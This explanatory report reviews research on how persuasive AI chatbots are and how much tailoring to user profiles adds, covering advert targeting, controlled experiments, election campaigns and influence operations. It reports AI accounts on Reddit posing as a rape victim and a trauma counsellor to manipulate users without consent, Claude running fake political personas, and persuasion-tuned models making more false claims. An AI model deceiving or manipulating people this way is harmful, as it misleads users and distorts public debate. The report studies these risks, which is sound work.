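| Always available to the advert system | The current conversation, general location and language |
| Available if personalised adverts are on | Past chats, memory and how the user has responded to adverts, depending on settings |
| What advertisers receive | Totals such as views and clicks, but no chats, memories or names |
| Where adverts may not appear | Near sensitive topics, including personal health, mental health and politics |
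| Effect on ChatGPT's answers | None, because adverts run on separate systems |

KIberblick's *ChatGPT-Werbung* (2026), citing OpenAI's privacy policy, explains that in the European Union ChatGPT uses past chats to target adverts only with the user's consent. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) describes a test in which the news site 404 Media found that advertisers could also upload lists of email addresses or phone numbers and aim adverts at the matching users. OpenAI replied that this requires at least 25,000 matches and that advertisers cannot see who matched. The minimum prevents an advertiser from singling out one person, but a large list could still consist of people another company has classed as impulsive buyers.

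OpenAI does not list mood among the signals its advert system uses, but the system uses the "context and intent" of the current conversation, and either may reveal a mood. Software must also detect conversations about mental health to keep adverts out of them. The published exclusions are based on topic, and the page includes no equivalent rule for someone who asks in a panic how to borrow £500 by tonight.

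### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose 5% of a service's 1,000 users are distressed. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not distressed | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flagged users, about 30%, are distressed. The detector is fairly good, but so few users are distressed that even a small error rate among the rest produces most of the flags.

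An advertiser may not mind that the detector is wrong about most of the people it flags, because it can still make a campaign profitable. Suppose each advert costs 1p, only distressed users buy, and one in 40 of them does, with each sale earning £5 before advertising costs. Showing the advert to all 1,000 users costs £10 and earns £6.25 on average, a loss of £3.75. Showing it only to the 135 flagged users costs £1.35 and earns £5 on average, a profit of £3.65.

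A regulator has more to worry about, because the company has wrongly labelled 95 people as distressed, and the label may affect what else they see. Any single flag is more likely wrong than right, so it cannot prove that a particular customer was distressed. The company could even cite the error rate to argue that it never knew who was distressed, although distress is six times as common among the people it targeted as among its users in general. If a regulator required the company to use the detector to protect people, 10 distressed users would go unprotected and 95 people who are not distressed might receive unwanted messages about helplines. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more people in distress.

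Optimised delivery is even harder to police, because it may produce no flags to count. An investigator would have to survey people who saw the advert and people who didn't, then compare the share of each group that was in distress at the time.

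## Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

An accurate profile helps a persuader only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose a campaign has two arguments for a new railway, one about jobs and one about travel times. The jobs argument moves half the public by 6 points and the travel argument moves them by 4, while for the other half the two effects are swapped. Sending everyone the same argument gains 5 points on average, and sending each person the more effective one gains 6. But if the jobs argument moves everyone by 6 points and the travel argument moves everyone by 4, the campaign should send everyone the jobs argument, and profiles won't improve the result.

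Experiments on tailoring also differ in their comparison groups. Some compare a tailored message with a generic one, and others with a message written for a different kind of person. The second comparison can make tailoring look much more useful than it is, because a mismatched message may do worse than a generic one. If a matched message scores 2 points above a generic one and a mismatched message scores 3 points below it, the gap between them is 5 points, although tailoring has added only 2.

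### Adverts matched to personality

The best-known evidence for tailoring comes from *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), in which Matz, Kosinski and colleagues described three Facebook advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. Facebook did not let advertisers select users by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages associated with a trait such as extraversion. Adverts matched to the trait drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or generic ones. The 50% figure comes from a beauty retailer's campaign, which compared matched adverts with mismatched ones. About 3.1 million people saw those adverts, and only 390 bought anything.

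Users were not randomly assigned to the adverts. Dean Eckles and two colleagues objected in 2018 that Facebook's software kept targeting the users most likely to respond, so the groups may have differed in more than the wording they saw.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues later used ChatGPT to write the messages. In their four studies, which had 1,788 participants and covered subjects such as exercise and charity, tailored messages had more influence than untailored ones, according to the summary in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026). But the studies relied largely on participants' ratings of the messages, and people can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds.

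*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found that matching adverts to personality worked for openness but not for neuroticism. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write one-line phone adverts for people high in one trait or the other, and showed them to 400 Americans. People high in openness rated the openness advert 4.14 out of 5, while other people rated it 3.71. People high in neuroticism were, if anything, less inclined than other people to buy after seeing the advert written for them. The study had no generic advert and compared different kinds of people, so open people may simply like new phones more. When participants saw four adverts together, two for each trait, 58% of choices went to the openness adverts, which may have been better adverts for almost anyone.

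### What the 81.2% figure means

The most frequently cited result in favour of tailoring by a chatbot comes from Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. They recruited 900 Americans for ten-minute written debates on questions such as whether pupils should wear school uniforms. Software assigned each participant a random side and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

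| Opponent | Odds of greater agreement with the opponent, relative to a human without personal data | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

The 81.2% figure comes from comparing GPT-4 with personal data to human debaters without it, so it combines the effect of the debater with the effect of the data.

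The 81% increase is also in the odds, not the probability, that a participant ends above a given point on the agreement scale. A participant with a 50% chance starts with odds of 1. Multiplying these by 1.81 gives odds of 1.81, which is a chance of about 64% (1.81 ÷ 2.81). A participant with a 20% chance starts with odds of 0.25, which rise to 0.45, a chance of about 31%.

Salvi and colleagues express the main result in the same way. In pairs of debates where one opponent was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This figure excludes ties, which are likely on a five-point scale. Meguellati and colleagues don't mention this exclusion when they report that GPT-4 outperformed humans in "roughly two-thirds of trials". The figure also doesn't mean that 64% of participants changed their minds.

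Comparing GPT-4 with the data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. Dividing 1.81 by 1.22 gives an odds ratio of about 1.49, which raises an even chance to about 60%. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about 4 times in 100 if tailoring had no effect. Each group had only 150 debates.

Dalmiere and colleagues describe the comparison correctly in their introduction, but later treat the 81.2% as a rise in the "probability of persuasion with personalization". They used that figure to calculate how many participants they needed for an experiment on training methods. An odds ratio of 1.81 converts to a standardised effect of 0.33, but the odds ratio of 1.49 for tailoring alone converts to about 0.22. Detecting the smaller effect would take more than twice as many people.

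The debate format may also have contributed to GPT-4's advantage. In every group except the one facing GPT-4 with access to personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had to argue for, perhaps because arguing for a position can persuade the person making the argument. GPT-4 may have benefited from preventing this shift, which would matter less for someone who is only reading a message.

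### Comparisons with a generic message

Larger experiments that compared tailored messages with a generic one have mostly found little or no benefit from tailoring. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages for 8,587 people. Messages that drew on the reader's demographic and political details moved opinion by 4.83 points, compared with 6.20 points for messages that did not. The difference could easily be due to chance, but tailoring showed no advantage.

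Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested tailoring and dialogue side by side. One experiment, with 1,862 Americans, was about immigration, and another, with 1,819, was about teachers' political views in the classroom. GPT-4 always argued against the participant's own position, in one of four ways:

- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the participant's survey answers
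- a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to draw out the participant's own reasons for changing their mind.

The researchers expected persuasion to increase in that order. Instead, attitudes generally moved by 2.5 to 4 points with no clear gain from tailoring, and the motivational interviews were often the least effective. The experiments could reliably detect differences above about 1.5 points, so they may have missed a smaller effect of tailoring.

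Hackenburg and colleagues had enough participants to find such an effect. Their three experiments covered 19 models and 707 political issues, and they personalised the conversations in three ways. They gave some models the participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it. They trained others on conversations labelled with the participants' views and nine further facts, such as age and party. They also built a reward model that used all this information to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. Personalisation added only 0.43 points on average, compared with the 8.5 points that the chatbots achieved without it, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

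The need for a comparison group is clearest in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (2025) by Lin, Czarnek and colleagues. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang explain in *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) that the chatbot in three of the 2025 paper's experiments adapted its answers to participants' stated political preferences. When the researchers later compared the chatbot's strategies, personalisation appeared to be the most effective. But the researchers had not assigned those strategies at random, and participants who revealed more about themselves may have both given the chatbot more information to use and been easier to persuade. A fourth experiment included a group whose chatbot did not personalise its answers, and found no significant difference.

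The same problem affects an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in which personalised conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%. As Yazan and colleagues point out, every conversation intended to persuade was personalised. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can weaken such beliefs, but it cannot show how much personalisation contributed.

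### Facts mattered more than profiles

Hackenburg and colleagues found larger gains when they changed how the models argued. A basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.34 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced an effect of 10.60 points, 27% higher. Some psychological strategies did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which presents an argument in terms of the listener's moral values.

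Training also made a large difference. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model that predicted how much a reply would change someone's opinion, then used it to choose each reply from at least 12 drafts. This added 2.32 points to the open models' baseline of 7.3, without using any profile of the user. Training those models only to imitate successful conversations had no clear effect on persuasion. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in OpenAI's later stages of training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

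These methods seem to work largely by increasing information density, which Hackenburg and colleagues measure as the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation. When they compared the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. On those figures, personalisation had about the same effect as one or two extra claims. Differences in the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all conditions. This is strong but indirect evidence for the mechanism, because an instruction to use more facts can also change a chatbot's tone or confidence.

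The extra claims were less accurate. When told to use information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. The same instruction lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model made the open models more persuasive but lowered their accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

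Falsehoods do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary instruction to use facts, but the test was weak because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones were not more persuasive either. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

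Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated what would happen if a persuader combined the most effective settings:

| | Average of the conditions tested | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims rated inaccurate | 16% | 30% |

By these figures, a user would face about seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, which leaves little time to check the claims.

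### When tailoring does harm

Tailoring can also make a message less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues asked 407 British adults about flood defences in a fictional city, so that nobody had an opinion beforehand. Participants read an expert assessment that recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, then talked to a chatbot based on GPT-5.4. The chatbot always used the same arguments against the experts but presented them in different ways. A tailored version offered to explain matters "based on your background" and used analogies from the participant's work, studies or hobbies. A warm version added greetings, praise and emojis. Two other versions had both features or neither.

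The neutral, untailored chatbot reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring alone and warmth alone each made the reduction about 7 points smaller on a scale of 0 to 100. With both features, the reduction was 3.6 points smaller than with the neutral chatbot, a difference that could be due to chance. The tailored answers were about 21 words longer, and the extra words contained no information about the flood defences, so they may have diluted the arguments. When the researchers adjusted for length and readability, the separate effects of tailoring and warmth were no longer significant.

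However, tailoring made no detectable difference to what participants decided. With every version of the chatbot, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, so the chatbot had considerable influence.

The harm may be greater when the profile is wrong. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports two experiments with 658 and 642 Americans. Each participant saw six short appeals for cancer charities and could split a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals were generic, some were tailored to the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to someone with the opposite profile. For example, a young, religious, conservative woman might see an appeal written for an older, secular, liberal man.

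In both experiments, people rated GPT-4.5's appeals as less persuasive when they were tailored to the wrong profile. In the second, these appeals scored 4.55 out of 7, about 0.4 points below both correctly tailored appeals (4.93) and generic ones (4.94), so tailoring to the correct profile did not raise ratings.

The results for donations were less consistent. In the first experiment, wrongly tailored appeals raised the least, and correctly tailored appeals did not raise significantly more than generic ones. In the second, correctly tailored appeals received 13.7% of the bonus on average, generic ones 11.1% and wrongly tailored ones 11.0%. Caffier and colleagues suggest that tailoring worked better the second time because the human writers were addressing people like themselves. This cannot explain any change in how GPT-4.5's appeals performed, because the researchers reused those appeals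 from the first experiment.

Correctly tailored appeals also received only about a quarter of a cent more than generic ones. Participants divided 10 cents among all six appeals, so the experiment could not show that a charity would raise more in total by tailoring all its appeals.

El Fraihi and colleagues had language models write adverts for a newspaper article, tailored to women, men, people aged 18 to 24 or people over 55, and tested them on Meta's platforms in Britain. The models changed the tone, added themes they associated with the group or emphasised parts of the article likely to interest it. None of these approaches significantly increased likes, comments and other engagement compared with a generic advert, and some reduced engagement for particular groups.

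In surveys, most groups also preferred the generic version, although it did no better than the others in the live test. Older adults thought their peers would like the one approach that had significantly reduced engagement in their age group. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to how people respond to an advert in their feed. But the live test was not a true randomised experiment, because Meta's software still chose which users saw each advert. People can also like or share an advert without being persuaded by it.

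### How accurate a profile has to be

An example with invented figures shows why the accuracy of a profile matters. Suppose a matched message moves opinion 2 points more than a generic one, and a mismatched message moves it 3 points less. If *p* is the share of people whose profile is right, the average gain from tailoring is 2*p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 3. Tailoring is therefore more persuasive on average only if more than 60% of the profiles are right.

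| Share of profiles that are right | Average gain over a generic message |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.5 points |
| 60% | 0 |
| 70% | +0.5 points |
| 85% | +1.25 points |
| 100% | +2 points |

More generally, if a match adds *b* points and a mismatch subtracts *c*, the profile has to be right more than *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*) of the time for tailoring to help on average. If a mismatch subtracts nothing, even a poor profile is useful.

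Many predictions of personality from online behaviour correctly place people above or below average only about 60% of the time, so the persuader in this example would gain nothing. Political affiliation is often easier to predict. Kosinski and colleagues predicted it from Facebook likes with 85% accuracy, which would give an average gain of 1.25 points.

A persuader can improve on these averages by tailoring messages only for people whose profiles are reliable. Suppose 40% of profiles are right nine times out of ten and the rest are little better than guesses. If the people with reliable profiles get tailored messages and everyone else gets the generic one, the gain is 1.5 points per person in the first group, or 0.6 points averaged over everyone. A platform can also learn which message works from people's responses, without using profiles, as advertising systems do.

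In most of the chatbot experiments, participants supplied their own information, so the profiles were about as accurate as they could be. The gains were small even so, and the same kind of tailoring may achieve less with inferred profiles.

### Why the results conflict

One possible explanation is that researchers have used the wrong kind of profile, but the evidence for this is weak. Teeny and Matz, as reported by Yazan and colleagues, argue that demographic details make a message more persuasive only if they matter to the recipient, and that personality or moral values should work better. But Salvi and colleagues found a gain with only six basic facts, and in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, moral reframing did worse than a basic instruction. The studies that used psychological profiles also tended to rely on ratings or mismatched messages, so it is hard to tell whether their results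 reflect the type of profile or the type of test.

Tailoring has less to add when the generic message is already strong. Argyle and colleagues reduced every text to a one-sentence summary and found that the tailored and generic messages made much the same arguments. GPT-4 changed the presentation more than the substance. Its generic messages may already have contained the points most likely to persuade each reader.

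This could also help explain Salvi and colleagues' result. They told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and with so little space, choosing the right point for the listener may matter a lot. They found no meaningful difference in style between the tailored and untailored debates and suspect that GPT-4 raised different issues. A chatbot that makes 25 claims does not have to choose so carefully, because one of them is likely to suit almost anyone. An experiment that varied both tailoring and reply length could test this.

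Results conflict even among studies of dialogue, so the difference between written messages and dialogue does not explain the conflict. Salvi and colleagues found a gain from tailoring in dialogue, Hackenburg and colleagues found a very small one, and Lin and colleagues found no significant gain. Dialogue does make the comparison harder, because even a chatbot without a profile can respond to the objections a user raises, so the "untailored" group still receives some tailoring. These experiments therefore measure what a profile adds to an ordinary conversation, which may be less than the full effect of adapting to someone.

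Prior opinions might matter too, since someone with a settled view may resist even a well-chosen argument. Salvi and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for GPT-4 with personal data on the topics where opinions were strongest. But the estimated increase in odds was 64%, with an interval from −15% to +216%, so the experiment does not show that the advantage was smaller there. Yazan and colleagues chose a subject on which nobody had an opinion, and tailoring still did not help. Argyle and colleagues found no general difference between tailored and generic messages among people with different starting views.

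Chance is probably part of the explanation. An experiment with 150 debates in each group can detect only a fairly large effect, so if the true effect is small, a significant result will usually exaggerate it. The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a more precise estimate, at least for political conversations with British adults. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) does not resolve the matter, because only one of its 12 comparisons between language models and humans involved personalisation, and that one came from the same GPT-4 debates.

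More capable models might make better use of a profile. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and none used the strongest models of late 2026. The most recent model was GPT-5.4, but Yazan and colleagues had written its arguments in advance. It could adapt the explanation to a participant's job or hobby, but not look for a different argument that would persuade that person.

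## AI persuasion outside the laboratory, and whether tailored campaigns divide a public

Chatbots may not need profiles of people to be very persuasive. In 2026, models that just argued from facts were more persuasive than professional persuaders. It is less clear whether people will listen to chatbots outside paid studies, and whether society will become more divided if they do.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

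*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for about 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or a model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A control group chatted with a model about a non-political topic.

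To find strong opponents, the researchers held a knockout tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited the best 87. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions, and hired 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

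| Human persuaders | Their effect on opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The models were especially persuasive with people who initially opposed the proposal. Of these, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

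The AI's lead over the debaters most likely came from how much it wrote. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the models produced 294 words in under a second. Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But when the researchers held the models to the debaters' length and speed, the number of checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the lead disappeared.

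The result fits the earlier evidence that facts matter more than profiles. The contest was narrow, however, because canvassers normally work face to face, where 294 words take about two minutes to say. The models also did not win by being more truthful. Participants' suspicion that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of their partner's claims that were false.

In the fourth experiment, canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children competed with Claude Opus 4.6 for donations to the same charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6p per person and the model an extra 21.3p. Linch (2026) objects in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that such small gifts may be a poor guide to real donations. This is a fair criticism of how far the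 result extends, but giving away even 20p is stronger evidence of persuasion than ticking a box.

### Chatbots against campaign adverts

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign adverts in two experiments involving 19,145 people and seven models. One issue was whether immigrants living illegally in the United States should pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge local residents. Talking with a chatbot raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, and a 30-to-60-second video advert raised it by 13.5.

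That was the only direct comparison with an advert, and it involved just four of the models. On the other issue, the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the advert with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier study, which gave 5.9 points for the advert against 13.6 for the chatbots. The second experiment added the three newest models but had no advert. All seven models would therefore probably beat an advert, but the experiments did not test this directly.

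A conversation also takes far more of a voter's time. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words, about four times as many as a narrator can speak in a minute. Chen and colleagues measured persuasion per person, but a campaign that has to pay for attention also cares about persuasion per minute.

The experiments also complicate the finding that facts persuade best. In the first experiment, instructing the models to rely on information made three of the four slightly more persuasive but cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

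### The cost of getting a voter to listen

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for the cost of winning voters' attention, which paid experiments leave out. They ran two experiments with Claude models, found them about as persuasive as campaign videos, and then simulated real campaigns. In *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, Hedrih (2026) reports their published estimate as $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded by a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

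Chen and colleagues nevertheless found that traditional methods are much easier to scale up. A campaign with more money can buy more television time, but it cannot easily find another million people willing to talk with an AI.

The cost of persuading a voter depends heavily on the cost of getting voters' attention. Suppose a campaign spends $6 to get one voter through a conversation with a chatbot, and one conversation in ten changes a mind. Each persuaded voter then costs $60. If the campaign runs out of easily reached voters and the next conversations cost $12 each, the cost per persuaded voter rises to $120, even though the chatbot is just as persuasive. A more persuasive model would lower that cost. The estimate of $48 to $75 may therefore be too high for the models of late 2026 and too low for a campaign that wants to reach millions of people.

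Few people seem eager to discuss politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, mentions that 73 of 8,000 people were willing to do so.

Getting voters' attention is no longer a problem when they start the conversation themselves. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports an estimate, from research for a Democratic-aligned firm, that chatbots receive 650,000 questions about politics every week. People are also more likely to trust a source they choose. Campaigns do not control the answers, but AI companies can influence them. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that if every campaign had the same persuasive models, power could pass to the companies that decide which positions those models can be used to argue for.

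### Fading effects and opposing arguments

The effect of a single conversation fades. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

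The effect fades more slowly over a few weeks. In the first experiment by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, a chatbot moved support for immigrants' access to benefits by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and 0.21 points remained five weeks later. The video's effect faded at about the same rate. A conversation shortly before polling day could therefore still matter when people vote, but one held many months earlier probably would not. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but researchers have not yet tested this.

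Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side, but none of these experiments let an opponent reply. They therefore measure how much one side can persuade voters when it is unopposed. If two parties use equally good chatbots, much of the effect may cancel out, and the advantage would go to whichever party reaches more people.

Suspicion of AI looks like a weaker defence. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes research by a political consultants' foundation in which voters distrusted videos more when they carried an AI disclaimer. But voters who distrust a video may still be persuaded by its argument. When Chen, Kalla and colleagues had one chatbot present itself as an AI and another pose as a human, the two were equally persuasive.

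### The Reddit experiment

From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran the closest thing to a field test of AI persuasion, without their subjects' knowledge. They used AI accounts to comment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a "delta" to anyone who changes it. Some comments responded only to the post. Others also used the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. A third group imitated comments that had earned deltas.

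According to the researchers' draft, 18% of the profile-based comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones and 9% of the imitations. The rate for human users was about 3%. The profiles added roughly one percentage point, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even in the field, the model's general ability mattered far more than tailoring.

The bots also used false identities. Linch lists a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to the Black Lives Matter movement. The forum's moderators complained that the researchers had manipulated users without their consent and broken the forum's rules on AI. The researchers replied that they had checked each comment for harm before it appeared and that the subject was important enough to justify the deception. The university formally warned the lead researcher, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team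 decided not to publish.

Linch thinks the deception makes the experiment more realistic, because malicious persuaders will lie too. It also makes the result harder to interpret, since an invented trauma may have persuaded people when the argument alone would not have. The experiment is good evidence that AI can persuade people outside a survey, but people post on r/ChangeMyView because they want their opinions challenged, so it does not show that AI can persuade those who have no wish to discuss politics.

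### Influence operations that study their targets

States and private contractors have also tried to combine AI with profiles. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University publicised documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the documents, the company had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures, and had software that could adapt propaganda to its targets. GoLaxy disputed this account. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to do or sell, but they do not establish that it changed anyone's mind.

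In the same year, Anthropic described a commercial operation that used its Claude models to run more than 100 fake political personas. Claude wrote comments and decided when each persona should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but none of their posts went viral.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that such failures are typical. OpenAI's first report on covert operations, in 2024, covered five campaigns, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads. Many operations have used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

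But these reports include only operations that the AI companies caught. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik argues that operators would do better to run open models on their own machines, because a company that hosts a model can detect and stop them. The most careful operations may therefore be missing from the reports, although they would still have to find an audience.

### The 2026 midterm elections

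American campaigns tried conversational AI on a large scale for the first time in 2026. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) explains that a person usually writes the first text message and the AI takes over if the voter replies. The systems also record what each voter cares about, which campaigns use to shape later messages. In *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, CBS News interviewed Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia who was using AI chatbots despite being "personally pretty against AI". He wanted more voters to feel that his campaign listened to them.

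Supporters of Chris Taylor, a candidate for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, used an AI assistant to text more than 1.1 million "undecided" voters, and just over 10,000 (about 0.9%) replied, Wisconsin Public Radio reported. A partner at another firm, Vector Political, told NPR that 5% to 10% of people respond, but the firm had sent 2.5 million messages and held only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about one for every hundred messages.

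Even if all 10,000 people who replied in Wisconsin had a full conversation, and it won over 20% of them, as in the immigration experiment, the campaign would have gained 2,000 supporters. That is fewer than one for every 500 people it texted. A gain of that size could decide a very close race, but it would be hard to see in the results of an ordinary one.

Tadepalli argues more broadly that if AI persuaded voters as well as it persuades people in experiments, the side that used it more should have gained in the midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that but did badly, and polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign that used AI for text conversations had a reply rate of 1.7%. Tadepalli concludes that experiments test persuasion in "easy mode", with volunteers who have already agreed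 to pay attention.

The argument about adverts is weak. AI made the videos cheaper to produce, but viewers still watched ordinary adverts and could not argue back, so the midterm spending does not test what the experiments tested. Nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the adverts, and polls can be wrong for many reasons.

Text conversations are a better test, but campaigns used them too little to affect a national result. Convos, one of the main suppliers, told NPR in July that it was working with about half of its target of 100 campaigns. To measure an effect, a campaign would have to text a random selection of voters, then survey both those it texted and those it didn't. The low reply rates are the strongest part of Tadepalli's case because they directly measure whether voters reply, a step the experiments skip.

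Linch agrees with much of this about the present and, judging more by real-world effects than by experiments, places AI's overall powers of social influence somewhere between those of an average person and an average professional. But in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argues that AI could soon exceed the best humans, and counts winning attention and building relationships among the skills that might improve. If that happened, today's reply rates would be a poor guide. This is a forecast, however, and better arguments alone would not make people answer a text message.

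### From persuasion to division

Even highly effective persuasion need not divide a society. Suppose two groups rate a policy from 0 to 100, with average ratings of 30 and 70. The table shows how three hypothetical campaigns would change the gap between them.

| Campaign | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 70 | 40 |
| One message moves both groups up by 5 | 35 | 75 | 40 |
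| Different messages push each group outward by 5 | 25 | 75 | 50 |
| Messages move each group a tenth of the way to 50 | 32 | 68 | 36 |

The first two campaigns are equally persuasive, since both move everyone by 5 points, but only the second widens the gap. Whether the gap widens depends on the direction in which each group moves, which experiments cannot show if they measure only the average effect on opinion. The size of the change also depends on how many people see the messages. If the messages that push people outward reached one person in a hundred in each group, the gap would grow from 40 to 40.1 points.

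Chatbots in experiments have often moved people away from their own side's views. In the second experiment by Chen, Kalla and Le, the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing opinion. A campaign that did this to everyone with equal success would bring the two sides closer together. But the researchers chose that design, and real campaigns have other aims. A party may gain more by stirring up its own supporters than by calming the other side's supporters.

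The table covers only issue polarisation. A message could deepen affective polarisation without changing any of these figures.

### Contradictory promises and wedge issues

Tailored campaigns could do political harm without pushing groups' opinions further apart. A candidate might promise farmers to keep a fuel subsidy and promise city residents to abolish it. Both groups may like the candidate more, and the gap between their views on the subsidy may not change. But they cannot hold the candidate to a single programme, and one of them will feel cheated after the election.

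Chatbots could produce such contradictions without anyone planning them, because a system that tries to please thousands of voters separately may promise each one something slightly different. Nathan Rifkin, whose company provides texting tools to progressive campaigns, told NPR that chatbots might give voters false information in the candidate's voice.

Campaigns can divide a public more directly by raising wedge issues, which split an opponent's supporters. Immigration is one example in a party whose voters disagree about it. The political scientists Sunshine Hillygus and Todd Shields argued in their 2008 book *The Persuadable Voter* that detailed voter data encourages candidates to raise such issues, because they can address the people who agree with them without provoking everyone else. A campaign can do this without changing anyone's opinion, by making an existing disagreement matter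 more.

During the 2016 American election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran one Facebook page for Texans hostile to Islam and another for American Muslims. That May, it used the pages to organise opposing rallies outside the same Islamic centre in Houston, and people turned up on both sides. The agency clearly aimed to push groups apart, but a single confrontation does not show that the country became more polarised.

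Gregory Eady and colleagues looked for a wider effect in a 2023 article in *Nature Communications*. They combined repeated surveys of American Twitter users with data on the Russian posts that could have appeared in those users' feeds in 2016. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and strong Republicans saw the most. Ordinary news media and politicians supplied far more political content than the Russian accounts. The researchers found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

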